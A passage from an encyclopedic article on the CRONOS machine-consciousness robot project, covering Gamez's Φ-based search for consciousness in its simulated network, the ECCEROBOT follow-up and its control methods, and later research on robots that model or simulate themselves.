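For MC4, Gamez used theories by Tononi, Metzinger and the engineer Igor Aleksander, who was also one of his examiners. Only Tononi's theory came with a ready-made calculation, of information integration, or Φ. To calculate Φ for a group of neurons, one divides the group into two parts, A and B, fills A with random activity, and measures how much information about that activity reaches B:

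EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

EI stands for effective information, and H for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the activity is. If A has no effect on B, their joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies, and the result is zero. Adding the result from B to A gives the total for that division. One repeats this for every possible division to find the one with the least effective information, allowing for the sizes of the parts. The effective information across that division is Φ. A group made of two unconnected halves has a Φ of zero, however active each half is. According to Tononi, the conscious part of a system is its "main complex", the group with the highest Φ.

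Finding the main complex requires examining every group of neurons, and in a network of this size the number of groups has more than 5,000 digits. Gamez estimated that the full calculation would take about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years. He and Newcombe therefore developed a shortcut that started from a single neuron, added neighbours, and kept each addition only if it raised Φ. Gamez also examined only a sample of the possible ways to divide each group, which tends to overestimate Φ because the sample can miss the division across which the group is most weakly connected. On small example networks with known answers, the shortcut found the highest-Φ group for each neuron, though it also identified some false groups.

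In the full network, Gamez identified a main complex of 91 neurons with a Φ of 103. It contained all of the Inhibition layer, most of the Emotion layer, and a few neurons from other layers. But he notes that some groups reached a Φ of 129 before they exceeded his size limit and he had to abandon them. If those values are right, the true main complex has a Φ of at least 129, and the 91 neurons are only the group with the highest Φ that his computers could finish analysing.

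For the other two theories, Gamez had to devise his own criteria. Aleksander emphasises "depiction", the representation of a world out there from the system's own point of view. Gamez looked for neurons that carried information about both the view and the position of the eye. From Metzinger's long list of constraints he took two that he could measure, integration and some persistence over time. He counted a neuron as conscious if its highest-Φ group included a layer with feedback loops. The theories gave very different predictions for the recorded run:

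| Theory | Where the network was conscious | Did it choose its eye movements consciously? |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi | Emotion and Inhibition | No |
| Aleksander | The two sensorimotor layers | No, but it carried them out consciously |
| Metzinger | Almost all active neurons | Yes |

No neuron was linked to consciousness by both Tononi's and Aleksander's theories. The neurons identified using Tononi's theory carried no measurable information about the view or the eye's position, so Gamez concluded that, under that theory, the network would have been conscious without being conscious *of* anything. Aleksander's theory predicted that the network would experience red and blue in an outside world but be unable to tell real colours from imagined ones.

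Gamez left transparency out of the calculation because he had no way to detect it, although it was the part of Metzinger's theory that mattered most to Holland. He argued that the network has no sensors for its own workings, so there was no reason to think it less transparent than a brain. This argument is weak, because a thermostat has no such sensors either. The network also hardly tests Holland's own hypothesis, since Gamez says that the layers tracking the eye's position could count as an internal model only "in an extremely limited sense".

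Gamez could not tell from any of the theories how much consciousness the network had. He would have liked to report, for instance, that it had 5% of the consciousness of an average waking human brain. But as far as he knew, Tononi had never calculated or measured Φ for a human brain, so there was nothing to compare the Φ of 103 with. Gamez also cites work by Anil Seth and colleagues showing that simple networks can have any value of Φ, which suggests that Φ alone may not measure consciousness. The information values he used for Aleksander's theory had no human reference point either. Gamez rated the network 0.43 on his own scale, where the human brain scores 1. The scale models people's intuitions about whether a system built in a certain way could be conscious, so the rating does not mean that the network was 43% conscious.

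Gamez nevertheless concludes that he can reasonably claim to have created "an extremely limited form of consciousness" for SIMNOS. The analysis supports only the weaker claim that some part of the network was conscious if one of these theories is correct and Gamez translated it correctly into a measurement. The network could not report any experience, so there was no way to check which prediction, if any, was right.

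### Can a simulation be conscious?

Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist at University College London, raised a more basic objection when Evans-Pughe interviewed him. He said that supercomputers simulate the weather in great detail, but nobody thinks the weather is in the computer. He asked why a computer that runs a model of consciousness should be conscious, though he added that he was not ruling it out.

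Gamez had already accepted part of this argument. He writes that simulated fear can be very different from real fear, just as a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. Success at MC2 therefore does not prove MC4. But he rejects the stronger conclusion that a computer cannot be conscious, which he discusses alongside the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages, and Searle argues that running a program likewise produces no understanding. Gamez replies that symbols might acquire meaning through links to images or sounds. He adds that brains and computers are both physical systems made of the same kinds of particles, so only research can establish whether their differences matter for consciousness.

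The reply about meaning is of limited use here, because SIMNOS's eye and the cubes it saw were simulated too. The physical argument does show that the comparison with weather cannot settle the question. Simulated rain makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, and nobody knows which of these consciousness resembles. Tononi's theory puts it closer to the calculator, because it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. But Gamez calculated Φ for the neurons described in his program, not for the computers that ran it. Their processors and memory chips are connected quite differently from the simulated neurons and could have a very different Φ. Gamez recommends that future work analyse such systems at several levels, including the computer's memory, to understand how simulated and physical systems differ.

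## What did later robots and researchers take from CRONOS?

CRONOS left behind a robot, a simulator and a small body of papers. Builders of later robots cite the project for its body. The roboticist Alan Winfield, whose robots simulate themselves before they act, cites *Architectures for functional imagination*, a 2009 article by Marques and Holland. The project's main publications were:

| Year | Publication | Contribution |
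|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *The Anthropomimetic Principle* | Design and construction of the robot |
| 2007 | *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* | Theory of the transparent self-model |
| 2007 | *Controlling an Anthropomimetic Robot* | First control tests, in simulation |
| 2008 | *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* | Demonstration of CRONOS choosing an action by simulating it |
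| 2008 | *Progress in machine consciousness* | Review of the field |
| 2008 | *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* | Neural network for SIMNOS and the search for consciousness in it |
| 2009 | *Architectures for functional imagination* | Designs for robots that try out actions internally |
| 2009 | *Functional embodied imagination and episodic memory* | Proposal to add memory of past events |

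### ECCEROBOT: from consciousness to control

In January 2009 Holland, who had moved to the University of Sussex, began a three-year European project called ECCEROBOT (Embodied Cognition in a Compliantly Engineered Robot). The project's website calls it a spin-off of CRONOS. It cost €2,999,276, of which the European Union paid €2,334,875, according to a copy of the EU's records, *ECCEROBOT*. Sussex coordinated the work. The other partners were the University of Belgrade, the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the University of Zurich and The Robot Studio, Knight's company in France.

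The official project description, CORDIS's *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*, lists three goals: to build such a robot, to describe and control its movements, and to use its human-like body to produce some human-like cognitive features. It does not mention consciousness, but some of Holland's earlier reasoning survived. Marques and colleagues argue that a human-like body will need control systems like those of the brain, and that these will shape what the robot can learn about the world. On this view, developing a human-like mind depends on controlling the body's movement. Nobody had an established method for controlling a body like this one.

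The project's first robot, ECCE1, was a rebuilt CRONOS. Marques and colleagues call it "a reworked version of CRONOS", and Wittmeier and colleagues call it "essentially a refurbished, sensorized Cronos". This is why the Science Museum Group catalogues a single object under both names. The museum dates the robot to 2005, while Wittmeier and colleagues date it to 2006.

ECCE1 had 43 actuators, or 44 by Wittmeier and colleagues' count, and two different shoulders. The left had a collarbone and a movable shoulder blade, as in a human, while the right had three ordinary hinges, so the team could compare the two designs. Small circuit boards around the body each controlled two muscles, because wiring everything to one central computer was impractical. The main problem was friction, both in the joints and where tendons rubbed against the body. Teflon surfaces and better motors reduced the friction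 on a test rig.

ECCE1 also lacked sensors for tendon tension and joint angles. Marques and colleagues expected ECCE2 to have both and to provide the series' first experimental performance data, but Wittmeier and colleagues report that it had no sensors when Knight's team completed it in 2010. ECCE3, from 2011, had a more detailed spine and a force sensor for every muscle. The original plan, on ECCEROBOT's objectives page, ended with ECCE3, but the team also built ECCE4, which had 54 actuators, a more humanlike shoulder girdle and spine, and a wheeled base.

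### Modelling the body

The Munich group replaced SIMNOS with Caliper, a simulator for tendon-driven robots. TUM's *ECCEROBOT* lists two 2011 papers on it by Wittmeier and colleagues, who summarised the method in their 2013 article. A physics engine from computer games calculates the motion of the bones. Each joint permits only certain movements and resists them with friction. The pull of a tendon is

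*F* = *k*Δ*x* + *D* × (rate of change of Δ*x*)

Δ*x* = *L*(total) − *L*(line) − *L*(rest)

Here *k* is the stiffness of the elastic cord, *D* is its damping and Δ*x* is how far it has stretched. *L*(total) is the distance between the two ends of the tendon, *L*(line) is the length of kite line let out by the motor, and *L*(rest) is the length of the unstretched cord. Suppose, with invented figures, that these lengths are 40, 28 and 10 cm. The cord has then stretched by 2 cm, and with a stiffness of 5,000 N per metre it pulls with 100 N when nothing is moving. If the motor winds in another centimetre before the bones move, the pull rises to 150 N. A tendon cannot push, so the simulator sets any negative force to zero. It then applies the force to the bones and the motor, calculates how far the motor turns, and updates the length of the line for the next step.

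A tendon modelled as a straight line would sometimes pass through a bone. Simulating tendons as soft objects that bend around bones was slow and sometimes unstable, so the team added invisible spheres for the straight lines to wrap around.

Knight had moulded the bones by hand, so the team had no design files and worked from photographs and laser scans. The first model of a test arm with 11 muscles was wrong by an average of 33 degrees at the elbow and 36 at the shoulder. A program then adjusted nine properties of each muscle, such as its stiffness and attachment points. In each of 250 rounds, it made 36 randomly altered models from six parent models and kept those that best matched 15 poses of the real arm. The average errors fell to 1.9 degrees at the elbow and 2.5 at the shoulder. They were equally small for new poses, but these were an easy test because the team had interpolated them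 between neighbouring old ones. The measurements came from an external motion-capture system, so the robot could not have corrected its self-model unaided.

### Six methods of control

Wittmeier and colleagues tried six methods, mostly in simulation or on small test rigs:

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a single muscle | Real actuator | Tension rose from 2 to 40 N in 318 milliseconds, then stayed within about 0.2 N |
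| Puller-follower | One joint, then a system of seven | "Satisfactory" after changes to deal with gravity and interacting joints |
| Computed force | Simulated arm with 11 muscles | Close tracking of the intended joint angles |
| Learning from random twitches | Real pendulum with four muscles | Error generally fell over 20 attempts |
| Learning by reward | Simulated torso with about 36 muscles | Hand struck 76% of randomly placed targets |
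| Stored experience plus feedback | Simple simulated arm with seven joints | Position error fell from as much as 6 mm to under 1 mm |

In the puller-follower method, one motor moves the joint while the opposing motor keeps its tendon just tight enough not to go slack. The method saves energy, but it does not work with ball-and-socket joints or muscles that cross several joints, both of which the robots had.

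Computed force control can handle such muscles. It calculates the torque each joint needs and then finds muscle forces that would produce it. In the earlier elbow example, the opposing muscles pull 3 cm from the joint, and holding a 1 kg weight requires a difference of about 98 N between them. The muscles could pull with 98 and 0 N, or with 148 and 50 N. The program selects the combination with the smallest sum of squared forces, subject to a minimum tension that stops the tendons going slack. With a minimum of 5 N, the forces are 103 and 5 N. In the real body, a muscle's leverage changes with posture, so a neural network first has to learn how the muscle lengths depend on the joint angles.

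The reward-based method simplifies the problem by controlling muscles in groups, with the muscles in each group sharing one signal in fixed proportions. Its 76% success rate is only for touching the target, and the hand seldom slowed enough to grasp anything. Alan Diamond, a doctoral student at Sussex, took the approach further on a simulated torso with 55 muscles. His thesis, *Bio-inspired approaches to the control and modelling of an anthropomimetic robot* (2023, first posted by the university in 2013), reports that the robot learned to reach with only two patterns of muscle activity, one after the other. Thirteen recurring muscle groups were enough to reconstruct these patterns with fair accuracy. When Diamond used the groups as building blocks, the robot learned the same task faster and better. However, it did worse on other reaching tasks the more they differed from the original, because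 it had learned habits suited to one task more than general facts about its body.

Diamond also proposed a controller that would use the simulation to predict the results of actions, much as Holland had planned for CRONOS. To test how well it compensated for delays, he had it control a second copy of the simulation instead of the robot. Precise compensation improved performance significantly, while a controller without it failed quickly as the model became less accurate. This test was easier than one on a real robot, because the experimenter chose any differences between the two simulations.

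Control of the full-size robot remained unsolved. Wittmeier and colleagues could not test their methods on it because it had no sensors for its joint angles, which are hard to measure in a ball-and-socket joint or a sliding shoulder blade. They hoped to infer the angles from the muscles, using an accurate model of the body. The robot would then need a self-model even to know its own posture. This supports Holland's engineering argument but is not evidence about consciousness. Their summary of results includes neither tests of human-like cognition nor the planned comparison with iCub, a conventional humanoid from another EU project.

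### Later robots with muscles and bones

The Munich group later built Anthrob, a 3D-printed anthropomimetic robot, and by 2015 was testing a neural-network controller on it. In Tokyo, Inaba's laboratory continued developing musculoskeletal humanoids, work it had begun before CRONOS. *Characteristics, Management, and Utilization of Muscles in Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2026), on the laboratory's robots Kengoro and Musashi, cites the ECCE1 paper. *Component Modularized Design of Musculoskeletal Humanoid Platform Musashi* (2024), first presented at a conference in 2019, cites Wittmeier and colleagues. These citations show that the researchers knew of the European robots, but not that they borrowed from them. Researchers in Tokyo had also been working since at least 2010 on springs that stiffen under tension. CRONOS could not brace its arm because it lacked such springs.

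Two other papers are closer to CRONOS in subject. *Antagonist Inhibition Control in Redundant Tendon-driven Structures Based on Human Reciprocal Innervation* (2024) cites the puller-follower method, which Holland helped to develop, and addresses the same problem of opposing muscles. *Adaptive Body Schema Learning System Considering Additional Muscles for Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2024) cites ECCE1 and describes a robot that learns a model of its own body and updates that model when muscles are added. The robot combines the two halves of CRONOS, a human-like body and a self-model, though it uses the self-model for control.

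The word "anthropomimetic" has since acquired a broader meaning. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) use "anthropomorphism" for human qualities that users perceive in a robot and "anthropomimesis" for human qualities that designers build into it. They divide anthropomimesis into aesthetic, behavioural and substantive kinds, and cite Holland and Knight for the substantive kind, which copies biological structures. Their usage, unlike Holland and Knight's, also covers a conventional robot with a human-looking face, which is anthropomimetic in the aesthetic sense.

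### Robots that simulate themselves before acting

Winfield, who works at the University of the West of England in Bristol, developed the engineering side of Holland's self-model. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models: A Route to Self-Aware and Hence Safer Robots*, connects the idea of putting a simulator inside a robot with research on machine consciousness, and cites Owen Holland's 2003 collection on the subject as well as the article by Marques and Holland. (The "Holland" he quotes from 1992 on the value of internal models is John Holland, who wrote about complex adaptive systems.)

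Winfield's simulator tries each possible next action and rules out the dangerous ones, and an ordinary controller chooses from the rest. In one of his examples, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. The simulator predicts that the robot will crash if it goes left and fall if it goes straight on, so it can only go right or stand still. The controller chooses right because that leads towards the robot's destination. Winfield considers such a robot minimally self-aware because it adjusts its behaviour to predictions about itself, but he does not call it sentient.

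*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), which Winfield co-wrote, tested the idea with six small wheeled robots in an arena 2.2 metres long. One robot had to cross from end to end while the other five, standing in for inattentive people, wandered around. Twice a second, the crossing robot simulated its possible actions 7.5 to 15 seconds ahead, including the other robots' reactions to one another. The researchers counted it in danger whenever another robot came within 22 cm. For comparison, it also made the crossing without the simulator, heading straight for the goal and swerving only when its sensors detected an obstacle.

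Over 54 real runs with the simulator and 54 without it, the simulator cut the average share of time in danger from 25.2% to 2.0%. The robot also travelled further, 2.65 metres instead of 1.93, and took longer to cross, 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6. The comparison favours the simulator, though. An overhead tracking system gave the simulating robot every robot's exact position, while the reactive robot could sense obstacles only a few centimetres away and so could not keep a distance of 22 cm. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sensing further rather than from predicting. The simulating robot also had an exact copy of the program that controlled the others, which it would not have for people in a corridor.

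The method was practical because the robots were simple enough to simulate at about 600 times real speed. Winfield notes that a model of the ECCEROBOT torso ran at only a quarter of real speed on a workstation, so simulating a two-second movement would have taken eight seconds. Diamond's thesis later reported a version that ran in real time, but simulating a movement still took as long as performing it, as with SIMNOS.

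### Recent research on robot selves

Researchers have since worked on similar questions, though no influence from CRONOS is documented. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (2024), Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska review robots that model parts of the human self. They separate a minimal self, which includes the sense of owning a body and causing its movements, from an extended self that includes memory and a life story. They think networks of predictive models could produce key features of both. CRONOS had no equivalent of the internal bodily signals, such as those from breathing and digestion, that many theories treat as the basis of the self, and Prescott and his colleagues point out that robots in general have almost none.

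People built SIMNOS, the robot's self-model, but newer robots increasingly learn their own, as the title of a 2025 article by Hu, Lin and Lipson, *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, suggests. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) concerns robots that distinguish themselves from others by matching the sensed position of their bodies with what they see. But many current robots have trouble with reflections, and according to *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a simple mirror can break their learned controllers. Such a failure need not mean that a robot lacks a self-model, because a mirror also duplicates every object in view.

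An experiment from Columbia University comes closest to Holland and Goodman's original question of whether a self-model would split off by itself. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down in a repeating cycle. They grouped the neurons in its controller that were active together and measured how much each group changed when the task changed. The largest group was more stable than the rest, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. This difference was much smaller in robots that only ever learned to walk. Damaging the stable group also harmed performance more than damaging a task-specific group did. The researchers found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

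They call the stable group a minimal "self", reasoning that the robot's body is the only thing all the tasks have in common, and they make no claim of consciousness. But the floor and gravity also stayed the same, so the group may represent them along with the body. The experiment also did not show that this part of the controller works as an internal model in Holland's sense. It does suggest that varied tasks can separate stable knowledge from changing knowledge without a designer imposing the split.

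In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) still pursues consciousness, but proposes to look for it in groups of simulated agents that exchange predictions about a shared world. He thinks consciousness arises from communication and not from modelling alone. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results. Its premise recalls Holland's doubts about a robot without language or social life.

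### Holland's prediction

In 2017, people online debated Holland's prediction that people under thirty would meet a conscious robot, which he had made in a talk that he said was already five years old. The blogger who publicised it objected that many AI projects have begun with a simple model, added abilities step by step and then stalled. He also wrote that people picture themselves picturing themselves and think about consciousness itself, and that it is hard to see how a model of objects in space could include that. He argued that if modelling is only one part of some deeper ability, starting with it might mislead researchers.

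Holland replied that the critic had misstated his idea. He argued that consciousness depended on the place of the self-model among the robot's other models, not on a model of the world alone. He also thought that intelligence and consciousness had little in common beyond their reliance on models, so failures in AI were weaker evidence against his theory than the critic supposed. His reply corrects the description of his theory but does not answer the point about self-reflection, because SIMNOS represented the robot's body, not its thinking.

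Holland said that at 70 he could not wait half a century for the meeting he had predicted, and he was setting up a company, Conscious Machines Ltd, in Bristol. He also predicted that within three years every major AI business would have a machine-consciousness team working with real or virtual robots, but this had not happened by 2020.
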